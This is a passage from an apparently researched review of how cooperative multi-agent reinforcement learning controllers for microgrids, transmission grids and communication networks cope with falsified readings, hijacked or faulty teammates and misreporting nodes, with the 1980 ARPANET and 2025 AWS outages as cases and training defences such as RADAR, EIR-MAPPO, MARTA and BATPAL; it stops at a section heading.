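
Δa ≈ J(o) × δ

A frequency error of 0.02 shifts the action by 0.1 if the entry for frequency is 5, and by 1 if the entry is 50. Neural networks can have very large entries, so a policy can turn a barely noticeable error into a large error in the set-point.

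The formula is correct for small errors, but it doesn't show that learned controllers are more fragile than conventional ones. A conventional controller also has to respond to its measurements, so it has a Jacobian too. The researchers cite earlier work for the claim that the Jacobian's entries can be large, but they report no values for their own agents and don't test a conventional controller under the same noise.

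### Two verdicts on microgrids

A microgrid is a small power network that can run disconnected from the main grid. When it does, its inverters have to hold the voltage steady themselves. In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) trained controllers for six inverters to do this cooperatively on a 14-bus network. The controllers worked well under normal conditions. The researchers then falsified the controllers' measurements in one test and altered the voltage set-points in another, and both attacks made the microgrid unstable. Taher and Sarwat see this as a fundamental limitation of conventional cooperative learning in hostile conditions.

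Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They simulated a microgrid with four generators and compared two learned voltage controllers with two model-based ones, which follow equations that engineers wrote in advance. The attacker could shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit and each frequency reading by up to 0.6 Hz. A learning algorithm trained the attacker to cause the largest possible deviation.

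The table shows the largest voltage deviation per run, averaged over the generators and 50 runs, when the attacker falsified the readings of all four generators. The researchers also tried each attack on the controllers it had not been trained against, and the last column gives the worst result.

| Controller | Attack trained on this controller | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, uses neighbours' readings | 0.166 | 0.169 |
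| Model-based, discards suspicious readings | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Learned with A2C | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| Learned with PPO | 0.048 | 0.066 |

PPO and A2C are standard learning algorithms, and MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO. Both learned controllers did clearly better than the model-based ones, but their advantage was smaller in the last column. Attacks trained on the model-based controllers did more damage to the learned controllers than attacks designed for the learned controllers did. The training had therefore not found the worst attack on the learned controllers, and 0.048 is too optimistic for PPO. That figure lies just inside the 5% band that the agents' reward favours, while 0.066 lies outside it.

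Shereen and colleagues suggest that attacks on the learned controllers are hard to train because these controllers act more randomly. If so, the controllers' advantage comes partly from the attacker's difficulty in learning, and it might shrink if the attacker trained more or the operator removed the randomness before installation.

Another possible reason is that the learned controllers depend less on their meters. The model-based controllers adjust continuously until their meters show 1.00, so a reading that is 0.1 too high leaves the true voltage 0.1 too low. The learned controllers pick each set-point directly from the two latest readings and may correct only part of an apparent error. That would protect them against false readings, but it could also make them slower to correct a real deviation.

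In almost all cases, falsifying the readings of two generators did nearly as much harm as falsifying those of all four, so an operator who protects half of the meters may gain very little.

Three differences between the studies help explain the conflict. The first is that Shereen and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own generator's voltage, and each agent acted only on its own readings. Such an agent has less reason to rely on its teammates than one trained on a shared objective, so it may have little of the weakness that cooperative training creates. Local readings alone can't explain the result, though, because the second model-based controller also ended up using only local readings on this microgrid, and its deviation was still 0.133.

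The attacks also differ in type. Shereen and colleagues falsified only measurements, within fixed bounds, while one of Taher and Sarwat's attacks changed the set-points directly. As explained earlier, an attacker who controls an agent directly can do at least as much harm as one who deceives it. A policy that responds cautiously to meter readings does not protect against an attacker who overrides its output.

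The two studies also differ in that Taher and Sarwat compare a team under attack with the same team undisturbed, while Shereen and colleagues compare it with other controllers under attack. A learned team can become unstable and still do better than a conventional controller. The results of Shereen and colleagues are good evidence that learning doesn't in itself make a controller fragile. But they tested neither a shared objective nor a hijacked agent, so their results are weak evidence that a team with a shared objective could cope with a hijacked member. A direct test would require training agents on the same microgrid with shared and with individual rewards, then letting one agent set harmful voltages.

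### Retraining with false readings and lost lines

Dini and colleagues tried to make their frequency controllers more robust by training them for another 100 episodes with falsified observations. In each step, the training program shifts every agent's observation by

δ = −ε × ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖

Q is the critic's estimate of future reward, and its gradient ∇Q with respect to the observation points in the direction that raises the estimate fastest. The minus sign reverses that direction, and ε sets the size of the shift. The agents act on the shifted observations, and the program uses the results to update the critics and policies.

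In charts of the simulated frequency, the retrained agents handled random noise in all three areas at once acceptably, and without noise they behaved much like the original agents. Dini and colleagues warn that this balance depends on the size of the shift and the length of the retraining.

One problem with calling this worst-case training is that the shifted reading may not lead to the agent's worst action. If the critic's action input stays fixed while the program calculates the gradient, as the formula suggests, the shift makes the grid look as bad as possible to the agent. The agent might respond to a false emergency with a harmless precaution, whereas a reading that hides a real emergency might prevent a necessary response.

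The other problem is in the published pseudocode, which stores the true observations with the actions that the false ones produced. The agents therefore practise recovering from wrong actions, but the policy update never directly pairs a false reading with a better response. This may still help, much as noisy actions during training seem to have helped MADDPG in the large study of robustness. But the final test used random noise, so it doesn't show how the agents would do against deliberately chosen false readings.

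Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, ran a more demanding test, though with one central controller instead of a team. The controller sets the inverters, batteries and other devices of a 123-bus power network with 20 solar plants once an hour. The attacker knows the controller's neural network and can shift every voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit. It searches for false readings that make the controller choose the action with the lowest estimated value, using either a single calculation or 20 rounds of refinement.

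The table counts how often a bus voltage was more than 5% from nominal during 50 simulated days.

| Training | No attack | Single-step attack | 20-round attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With single-step attacks | – | 0 | 257 |
| With 20-round attacks | – | 0 | 0 |

Training against the stronger attack removed all violations under both attacks, but training against the weaker one did not. Both kinds of training raised the score without an attack, from −7.11 to −6.88 and −6.73, perhaps because ordinary training had included too few difficult situations. Training for robustness therefore doesn't always reduce normal performance, at least when ordinary training leaves room for improvement.

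An operator who compared only average rewards would have prepared for the less dangerous attack. The single-step attack lowered the ordinary controller's reward more than the 20-round attack did, to −23.34 compared with −19.96, but caused far fewer voltage violations. The two measures can differ because the reward also includes power losses and the wear from switching devices.

The absence of violations is surprising, because the attacker could falsify every voltage reading by twice the permitted deviation. The controller may have learned to rely less on these readings and to choose settings that are safe under most conditions. Such cautious settings may have been enough because the tests used only three daily load patterns, each varied by up to 20%. A fault or a load pattern outside that range could require the controller to rely on its voltage readings again.

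Retraining also helped the transmission-grid controller that had failed after losing a line or two. Pan and colleagues trained the KAIST controller normally, then continued training it while an attacker disconnected lines. They kept the attacker's policy fixed because earlier research had found that training both sides in turn was slow and did not improve robustness. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout, again out of 864.

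| Attacker during retraining | No attack | Random lines | Lines chosen by a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training with random outages did little to help the controller withstand well-chosen ones, and may even have made it more vulnerable to them. The controller did better in every test, including the one without attacks, when it had trained against a trained attacker. Even so, under a trained attack the best controller lasted an average of 333 five-minute steps, or about 28 hours of a three-day test, before the grid blacked out.

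## Communication networks: from one faulty node to lost traffic

Data crosses a communication network in packets, and each router holds incoming packets in a queue until it can send them on. Unlike an overloaded power line, which trips, an overloaded router makes packets wait, then discards new arrivals once its memory is full. A misbehaving node can cause this overflow at a neighbour that is working correctly.

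### From load to delay to loss

Suppose a router can send 100 packets a second. In the simplest model of queueing theory, where packets arrive at random moments and take random times to send, the average time a packet spends at the router is

delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 80 arrivals a second the delay is 1/20 = 0.05 seconds, and with 95 it is 1/5 = 0.2 seconds. A 19% increase in traffic therefore quadruples the delay. At 100 arrivals a second the formula no longer applies, because the queue has no stable average length.

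Suppose a router can send 100 packets a second and normally receives 80. If a faulty or hijacked neighbour diverts another 30 packets a second to it, its queue grows by 10 packets a second. A queue with room for 50 packets fills in about five seconds. After that, the router loses at least 10 packets a second, and the packets that get through wait about half a second. The router discards packets regardless of where they came from, so about seven of every ten lost packets come from its original traffic.

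Most senders resend lost packets, which adds to the load. If senders send 110 new packets every second and resend each lost one a second later, the router receives 110 packets in the first second, 120 in the second and 130 in the third, but still delivers only 100 each second. The resent packets also cross the earlier routers on their path again, so the congestion reaches links that the misbehaving node never used.

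Congestion can outlast its cause. Suppose senders repeat any packet that the recipient has not acknowledged within 0.4 seconds. If packets wait half a second in the queue, senders send each one at least twice, even if it was only late. When the diversion ends, the 80 new packets a second still produce 160 arrivals a second, which keep the queue full and the wait above 0.4 seconds. Engineers call this congestion collapse. Internet senders avoid it through congestion control, slowing down when they detect loss or delay.

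### What learned controllers decide

In learned routing, the agents are usually the routers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, put one agent at each entry point of a network. Each agent observes its own recent traffic and the load and capacity of nearby links, and decides what share of the traffic for each destination to send along each of several paths. All agents share the reward

r = −U × exp(A)

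where U is the utilisation of the busiest link in the network and A is a penalty for sending highly variable traffic over low-capacity paths. During training, a shared critic rates each router's choice by comparing it with alternatives while the other routers, which are also learning to cooperate, keep to their choices.

Satellites can route traffic in a similar way. *Queue-Aware and Resilient Routing in LEO Satellite Networks Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liaq, Tajeri and Hu, 2026) simulates 1,584 satellites that each pass packets to one of four neighbours. The reward favours short queues, progress towards the destination and reliable links, and penalises loops. Each satellite observes its neighbours' queue lengths. If a satellite sending 100 megabits a second had 100 packets of 64 kilobits waiting but reported an empty queue, it would look 0.064 seconds faster than it is. Every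 satellite starts with a copy of the same neural network, so all four neighbours might make the same mistake.

The idea of routers that learn to cooperate is much older. In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, first published in 2001, Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025) trained simulated routers that avoided choices good for one router but bad for the group.

Congestion controllers run on the senders. They observe packet losses and the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement, and adjust how much data the sender may have in transit. Developers usually train them individually rather than as a team.

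On the radio side, a base station or access point may choose its transmit power. *Scalable and Sample Efficient Distributed Policy Gradient Algorithms in Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2022) gives each link a reward equal to its data rate minus a cost for power, and the agents maximise the total. They depend on one another because one link's signal is interference for the next:

rate = log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

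If a phone receives a signal of 8 units with 1 unit of noise and 1 of interference, its rate is log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If a neighbouring base station gets stuck at seven times its normal power, the interference rises to 7 units and the rate falls to log₂(2) = 1. The phone loses 57% of its data rate even though its own base station is working normally.

Many of the newer radio controllers are software applications for Open RAN, an architecture in which base stations from different makers report to a common controller. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), the fast applications allocate radio capacity and direct beams every 10 milliseconds to one second, and reinforcement learning is now the main way to build them. Because training is so expensive, operators increasingly get finished policies from outside suppliers and may install an agent without having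 seen its training.

### How much spare capacity a reward leaves

The margin against a misbehaving neighbour depends on how the reward weighs traffic against delay. Suppose senders decide how many packets λ to put through the router with a capacity of 100, and share the reward

r = λ − k / (100 − λ)

The value of k sets how many packets a second are worth giving up to shorten the average delay by one second. The reward is highest when the spare capacity, 100 − λ, equals the square root of k. With k = 25, the senders learn to use 95% of the router's capacity, leaving 5 packets a second spare. To absorb the 30 diverted packets a second, they would have to leave more than 30 spare, which requires a k above 900. A designer would normally base k on how much users dislike waiting and, as with the inverters' voltage penalty, would not account for a faulty neighbour.

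A reward that counts only traffic is the extreme case, because it gives unused capacity no value. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Counteracts Delayed CSI in Multi-Satellite Systems* (Aristodemou, Omid and colleagues, 2026) describes satellites trained with such a reward to maximise the total data rate of their users.

The reward in *MATE* spreads the load by penalising the busiest link, so not every shared reward in networking pushes links towards their limits. In one of the paper's examples, moving some traffic to another path lowers the highest utilisation from 26% to 21%. But this protection is designed for bursts in customer demand, and the agents learn from past traffic records, which may not contain anything like a hijacked router's diversions. An operator can also use up the gain by adding traffic, since a network whose busiest link drops from 26% to 21% can carry about 24% more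 before that link is as busy as it was.

High utilisation also lowers the number of misbehaving agents a system can tolerate. *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop* (Francos, Garces and Gil, 2025) proves that a stable routing policy becomes unstable, and the backlog has no upper limit, once the share of delaying agents exceeds a threshold. The paper studies taxis, but the principle also applies to packets. Suppose ten servers can each handle 4 requests an hour, 36 requests arrive every hour, and a misbehaving server handles only 1. With one misbehaving server, the capacity is 37 requests an hour and the system keeps up with demand. With two, the capacity is 34 and the backlog grows by two requests every hour. If only 30 requests arrived every hour, the system could tolerate three misbehaving servers.

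### One base station that misreports

Few recent experiments on communication networks isolate a single misbehaving member. The clearest is *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025), which connected real Open RAN control software to a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones. A cell is the area that one base station serves. In each round, the cells report their traffic and signal quality. One application picks out phones with poor service, a second predicts the quality each neighbouring cell could offer them, and a third moves them to the most promising cell.

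The researchers then let cell 5 alter its own reports so that the predictor overrated it. They started the honest and dishonest runs from the same conditions. The table gives the average number of phones in each cell.

| Cell | All cells honest | Cell 5 misreports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.14 | 8.81 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 4.21 |
| 3 | 14.01 | 14.31 |
| 4 | 4.59 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 10.61 |
| 6 | 14.34 | 8.21 |

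Cell 5 ended up with about two and a half times as many phones. (The abstract's figure of "248.5% greater" is the ratio, and the increase is 148.5%.) Cell 6 lost 43% of its phones, nearly as many as cell 5 gained, and the other four cells barely changed. When cell 1 also misreported, cell 6 lost about half of its phones.

The motive here was money, since one operator may pay another to serve its customers. A saboteur could use the same false reports to attract phones and then serve them badly. Aizikovich and colleagues counted phones but did not measure how much data the network lost, and their averages seem to come from one run of each scenario. More importantly for cooperative learning, the deceived component was a central statistical forecast rather than a team of agents with a shared reward, so the experiment doesn't show how learned teammates would react. It does show that one false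 report can shift load between nodes that report honestly.

Other uses of the same reports could fail more dramatically. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) examines six of them and rates the danger highest for moving phones between cells and for saving energy. An energy-saving application that receives false reports of low demand may switch off a group of cells and leave an area without coverage. An application that allocates radio capacity may take it away from a high-priority service because false reports make the service seem not to need it. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they did not measure the consequences. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) adds that the false data can come from hijacked phones.

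A misbehaving application can do similar harm from inside the controller, where applications share a database. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes how an application that processes performance data for others could distort the data and degrade every application that relies on it. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) cites 2024 experiments in which malicious applications misled a program that recognises radio interference, markedly reducing its accuracy and, with it, the network's throughput. Aizikovich and colleagues cite another earlier test, in which falsified phone measurements cut the coverage rate of a learned traffic-steering controller by up to 50%. Both attacks targeted a single learned program, so neither test shows an error spreading through a cooperative team.

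### Bad conditions and dead nodes

Tests of other disturbances often favour the learned controllers. In Chen, Ahmed and colleagues' *CCLab* (2026), a trained adversary varied the bandwidth of an emulated link to make congestion controllers perform as badly as possible. Two learned controllers lost 7% and 12% of their bandwidth utilisation, while four conventional ones lost 17% to 30%. When the adversary falsified the shortest measured travel time by up to 50%, the learned controllers lost 3% and 8%, while two conventional ones lost 10% and 15%. The researchers found that the learned controllers adjusted more precisely to changes in bandwidth. These results agree with Shereen and colleagues' microgrid tests, but each test involved only one controller, with no teammate to mislead it.

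Learned routing can also cope well with nodes that stop working. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Routing in Eisenstein-Jacobi Interconnection Topologies* (2026) compared it with greedy routing, which always moves a packet as close to its destination as possible. Depending on how many nodes were faulty, greedy routing failed to deliver 35% to 90% of the time, while learned routing failed 0% to 9% of the time. In *MATE*, the learned routers handled most of the tested link failures better than a centralised learned method. As on a power grid, a breakdown is easier to handle than misbehaviour, because neighbours can route around a dead node, but a misbehaving router can keep accepting packets and send them the wrong way.

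An attacker outside the team can also interfere with learning. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026), a jammer disrupts selected transmissions of a base station that is still learning how to divide its capacity between services. The failed transmissions lower the base station's reward, so it learns to divide capacity badly. None of these experiments tests a single hijacked router or base station in a team trained on a shared reward, so any estimate of that risk in communication networks is still an extrapolation from games, robots and small models.

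### The ARPANET, October 1980

Engineers have long known that one node can bring down a network whose nodes trust each other. This happened on 27 October 1980 to the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains what went wrong.

Every node sent out a status update at least once a minute, listing its working lines and the delay on each. The other nodes passed an update on if it was newer than the last one they had accepted from the same source. To tell which was newer, they compared sequence numbers, which ran from 0 to 63 and then started again. Update n counted as newer than update m if

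n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32

Node 50 had apparently issued an update numbered 44. One of two malfunctioning nodes then seems to have dropped bits from this number while resending the update, so copies numbered 40 and 8 also entered the network. By the rule, 44 is newer than 40, and 40 is newer than 8, but 8 is also newer than 44 because 44 − 8 = 36. Whichever copy a node held, one of the others looked newer, so the nodes accepted and forwarded the three copies in an endless cycle.

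The copies filled the nodes' memory and took up most of their computing time. The nodes had no room left for the short messages neighbours use to test the line between them, so they marked working lines as dead. Node 50 itself was offline during the outage. Restarting individual nodes did not help, because their neighbours sent them the bad updates again. Engineers took up to an hour to find a remedy, which was to make every node ignore node 50. Installing it took several more hours, because the engineers could reach the remote nodes only through the failing network.

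The nodes checked updates for errors in transit, but did not always do so when they rebuilt one from memory to resend it. Once a corrupted update had passed the checks, every node accepted it and forwarded it to its neighbours as valid. The network also stayed down even after the source of the update had stopped transmitting.

The ARPANET case is less informative about learned policies. Rosen stresses that the routes were correct and that the flood of updates caused the harm. A misbehaving learned router would more likely harm its neighbours by choosing bad routes. The ARPANET's engineers could find the flaw by reading the rule and working through three numbers. A learned policy might ignore a strange update or overreact to it, and engineers would have no comparable rule to read to find out which.

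### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

A much larger outage began late on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a company that rents out computing power and storage. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, automated programs with the same task interfered with each other. Three of these programs, which AWS calls Enactors, kept the internet addresses of a database service up to date. They worked independently so that if one failed, the others could continue.

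One Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another Enactor had installed a more recent one. The slow Enactor overwrote the recent plan with its older one. The fast Enactor then deleted the older plan in a routine clean-up, even though it was back in use. This removed every address of the database service in that region and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Staff had to restore the addresses by hand, which took until 2:25 in the morning.

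The trouble continued because other systems depended on the database. One of them manages AWS's physical servers and had lost its regular contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all at once, but the attempts took so long that they expired before finishing, and the system queued new ones. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and the same pattern occurs when senders repeat packets too early. Engineers ended it by limiting new work and restarting machines to empty the queues. Later, unreliable health checks led another automatic system to take working equipment out of service, until engineers switched that function off. The whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours.

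No Enactor was hostile, and each followed its program. But each program depended on an assumption about the other Enactors that no longer held, such as that none of them would still apply a much older plan. Running three copies protected the service against losing one, but not against interference between them. Because the Enactors had fixed rules and no reward, the outage can't show whether training agents together makes such interference more or less likely. Learned agents that act on delayed information could face the same timing problem, and it would be harder for their engineers to find than it was for AWS.

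### Lost data and damaged equipment

Nisioti and colleagues say the typical harms are lost information when a node overflows and physical damage when a component is overloaded. Lost data is often easy to replace because the sender still has a copy. Rosen reports no damage from the ARPANET collapse apart from the outage itself, and AWS cleared its backlog of queued messages within hours of the repair. An overheated transformer has to be repaired or replaced, which can take months. Protective relays usually prevent such damage, so the more common harm on a grid is also an outage. However, delivering electricity later does not make up for what customers missed during a blackout.

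Some communication can't wait either. During the AWS outage, companies using its call-centre service could not make or take calls normally. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence. Such a failure would be more dangerous for an emergency line than for a retailer, because someone calling an ambulance may not have time to try again the next day.

Control signals for power grids are just as urgent. In the Iberian blackout, two large groups of plants disconnected about a second apart, so a command that arrived two seconds late would have missed both events. A late command can also make matters worse by overwriting a newer one, as the slow Enactor's plan did. If a congested router keeps new measurements from reaching a grid controller, and the controller keeps using the last voltage it received while the true voltage changes, the effect is the same as that of a false reading.

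## Training agents to expect a misbehaving teammate

In ordinary cooperative training, agents never meet a teammate that works against them, but researchers can add such teammates to the simulator. RoM-Q instead built the worst case into its table of values, which works only for very small systems. The retrained grid controllers practised with false readings and lost lines rather than hostile teammates. For larger teams, researchers usually train adversaries as neural networks alongside the agents. What the agents learn then depends on how many adversaries they meet, how harmful those adversaries are and whether the agents can identify them.

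### Assuming that the others are hostile

M3DDPG, which Li, Wu and colleagues published in 2019, extends MADDPG with a very pessimistic assumption. Each agent i learns the policy that does best if all the others act to lower its reward:

max over πᵢ, min over **a**₋ᵢ, of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ)

M3DDPG follows the same training cycle as MADDPG, except that when it updates an agent, it replaces the teammates' actions with more harmful ones. Finding the worst combination of actions would take too long, so it shifts the teammates' actions only slightly, in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate.

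This assumption can make agents too cautious when nothing is wrong. Suppose two agents can each collect a small item alone, worth 1 to the team, or a large item together, worth 6. An agent that expects a hostile partner also expects to get nothing by going for the large item, so it takes the small one. If both do this, the team earns 2 instead of 6, although neither was hostile. If the partner goes for the large item whenever it isn't hostile, joining it earns more on average than taking the small item, unless the partner is hostile more than five times out of six.

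The caution also doesn't reliably protect the team. In StarCraft tests, *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* found that a hostile marine easily misled teams trained with MADDPG or M3DDPG. In one replay, the marine drew two teammates away from the battle, leaving the last one to face three enemies alone. M3DDPG may fail partly because its small shifts never produce an agent that is hostile from start to finish.

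*Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) varies the number of hostile agents instead. In its method, RADAR, every agent has a normal policy and an antagonist policy that learns to lower the team's reward. For each training phase, the program draws a fraction between 0 and 1. In each of the phase's ten episodes, it randomly selects that fraction of the agents, rounded up, to follow their antagonist policies. The program updates the normal policies after one phase and the antagonist policies after the next. RADAR estimates each side's value as the sum of its members' values, a technique called VDN, because a sum can handle teams of any size.

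The tests used a hunting game with 4 or 8 agents and a simulated factory in which 4 or 16 agents each had to visit a series of machines. RADAR had the best worst-case result in three of the four set-ups and roughly equalled the ordinary cooperative methods in the fourth. M3DDPG came last in all four, with and without hostile agents. Phan and colleagues explain that if a task is too hard for one agent alone, an agent that expects no help rarely earns a reward to learn from. They saw a similar problem when they trained RADAR with all but one of the agents hostile. The team improved quickly at first, then declined as the hostile agents learned to block the remaining one.

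To measure normal cooperation, the researchers paired half of each team with cooperative agents from a different training run. RADAR did slightly worse than the ordinary methods in three set-ups and better in the factory with 16 agents. Part of the loss may come from rounding R × N up, which puts an antagonist in practically every training episode. With four agents, a quarter of the episodes contain only antagonists. The team therefore gets almost no practice in normal operation. The worst-case results may make RADAR look better than it is, because Phan and colleagues trained the hostile test agents with versions of RADAR itself.

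### Working out who is compromised

EIR-MAPPO, the method in the *Bayesian Game* paper, assumes that at most one agent is hostile in each episode. That agent may do anything and stays hostile until the end, but its teammates don't know which one it is. Let θ stand for the answer, either one of the agents or none. A defence that never learns the answer has to choose one compromise for all cases:

max over π of E over p(θ) [ min over the adversary's policy of V_θ ]

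Here p(θ) is the probability of each case before the episode starts, and V_θ is the team's value in that case. The paper counts RoM-Q and RADAR's predecessors among such defences. EIR-MAPPO replaces p(θ) with p(θ | h), the probability of each case given what the agent has observed so far.

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the inverter next to an agent's own has been hijacked. The neighbour then absorbs reactive power while the voltage is low, which a working inverter does 5% of the time and a hijacked one 50%. Each such observation multiplies the odds of a hijacking by ten, so the probability rises to 9% after the first, 50% after the second and 91% after the third. The agent can keep cooperating at 9% and start compensating for its neighbour at 91%.

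An exact calculation would require the policies of all other agents, which an installed agent doesn't have. EIR-MAPPO therefore trains a belief network to estimate the probabilities from the agent's own history, and the agent's policy receives the estimate as an extra input. This training is possible because the simulator records which agent is hostile. In each training cycle, the program chooses one agent to be hostile, plays several episodes, and updates the belief network, the critic, the team and the adversary. The adversary learns faster than the team so that it stays close to the most harmful response.

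The tests covered a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three, in which the team was evenly matched if one of its marines turned hostile. Against newly trained adversaries, EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum reward in all three. It did as well as a version that was given the hostile agent's identity, and it matched ordinary MAPPO when there was no attack. Averaged over all the disturbances tested, it beat the other methods by about 6% in the first two games and 25% in StarCraft.

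In a replay of a team without beliefs, the hostile marine moved forward as if to help. Two damaged teammates fell back to let it take over, and a third was left exposed and died. EIR-MAPPO teams kept using their usual tactics, with healthy units shielding damaged ones.

Reports conflict on whether EIR-MAPPO withstands false observations. The *Bayesian Game* paper reports that it did, even though it was not trained on them, while the large study by Li and colleagues cites it as a defence that remained vulnerable to them. Both may be correct, since EIR-MAPPO could do better than the alternatives under false observations and still perform much worse than it does without them.

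Under a worst-case adversary, a policy with beliefs is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best compromise only as time goes to infinity, when the beliefs have settled on the truth. This condition matters outside games because an intruder that behaves normally at first provides no evidence, and it may need only one harmful action.

### Faults at the worst moment, and several at once

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, focus more on malfunctions, such as stuck actuators, than on clever opponents. They argue that training against an adversary that is active at every step makes agents too cautious. Random faults leave them not cautious enough, because many occur when little depends on the faulty agent. An early version of their method, MARTA, appeared in 2025 as *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with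 Adversarial Budget Constraints*.

MARTA adds a network called the Switcher, which decides at every training step whether an agent malfunctions and which one. A malfunctioning agent acts either at random or according to a harmful policy. The Switcher learns to maximise

−E[ Σ γᵗ × (rₜ + c × fₜ) ]

where rₜ is the team's reward, fₜ is 1 if there is a malfunction and 0 otherwise, and c is the price of causing one. Suppose a malfunction costs the team 2 points on an open road and 30 at a junction. With c = 5, the Switcher causes malfunctions only at junctions, and with c = 0 it causes them everywhere. In a simulated road network, it did concentrate on junctions and on the points where cars enter and leave. Engineers who can't decide on a price can give the Switcher a fixed budget of malfunctions instead.

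The table shows average rewards in games with malfunctions, for teams trained with QMIX and with VDN.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |

MARTA improved results in every row, but the size of the gains is uncertain. The largest gain, 116.7%, is a rise in reward from 2.57 to 5.57. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the runs that averaged 2.57 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.14. Even 5.57 is a poor result on the usual StarCraft scale, where the maximum reward is 20. In foraging, the gain was 44.6% with QMIX but only 3.2% with VDN, which already performed well without MARTA.

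MARTA and EIR-MAPPO did about equally well in tests where the same agent failed throughout. MARTA did better when the fault could move to a different agent at every step, as expected, because EIR-MAPPO's beliefs assume that the faulty agent stays the same. MARTA adds almost no computation at run time because the engineer removes the Switcher after training. But the rewards in the table come from games with malfunctions, so they don't show how much MARTA reduces performance in normal operation.

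An operator may also face several compromised agents. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, consider an attacker that controls any group of up to k of the n agents. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Nika and colleagues define an adversarially robust version that accounts for possible corruption, and they prove that one always exists, even if the agents have different rewards. They also give a practical training method, ART, in which the agents adjust their policies to raise their rewards while the adversaries adjust their own policies to lower those rewards.

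Proving that an equilibrium exists does not guarantee that the team performs well in it. If the task is impossible without the corrupted agents, even the best response fails. As with RoM-Q, the number of cases grows quickly when more agents may be corrupted.

### Grading adversaries by the harm they do

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, point out that a faulty agent, or an attacker with some other goal, may behave quite differently from a worst-case adversary, and a team trained against only one adversary may not be able to adapt. The training may also miss the true worst case, because the learning algorithm can get stuck on an adversary that small changes don't make more harmful. Their method, BATPAL, trains the team against adversaries of several degrees of severity.

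To measure severity, Kazari and Dán first train an ordinary cooperative team, which serves as a fixed reference. The severity of an adversarial policy ρ is the share of the possible damage that it does to this team:

η(ρ) = (V_max − V(ρ)) / (V_max − V_min)

V_max is the reference team's value when nobody misbehaves, V(ρ) is its value when one agent follows ρ, and V_min is its value when that agent follows the most harmful policy. Severity is the fraction of the possible damage that the agent does, from 0 for a harmless agent to 1 for the worst one. In Lin and colleagues' StarCraft battle, V_max was 15.3 and V_min was 4, so an adversary that reduces the value to 9.65 has a severity of 0.5.

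BATPAL divides this scale into K equal levels, usually four. In the StarCraft example, level 1 covers adversaries that leave the reference team with a value of about 12.5 or more, and level 4 covers those that leave it with less than about 6.8. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a victim and a severity level at random, or decides that nobody misbehaves.
2. It plays episodes in which the victim follows the adversarial policy for that level, some with the team in training and some with the reference team.
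3. It updates the adversary to do as much damage as possible to the team in training, while its damage to the reference team stays within the chosen level. A penalty rises steeply as the adversary approaches the edge of the level, and if it strays outside, the next update pushes it back.
4. It updates a belief network that estimates the victim and the level from an agent's history.
5. It updates the team's policy, which receives these estimates as an input.

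The reference team is necessary because the team in training keeps improving, so the same adversary would do that team less harm over time and change levels.

Kazari and Dán support the method with several proofs, but some of them promise little in practice. One shows that adversaries with different severities must also behave differently, by at least

(1 − γ)²/2 × (difference in value)²

on the Kullback–Leibler measure. With γ = 0.99 and a difference of half the StarCraft range, that is about 0.002, and two almost identical policies can differ by that much. Another proof limits how far a policy trained for level k can fall short of the best response, to k/K of the range between V_max and V_min. But the undefended reference team satisfies the same limit, because the definition of severity already restricts how much a level-k adversary can take from it. The case for BATPAL therefore rests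 mainly on its test results.

### What BATPAL achieves

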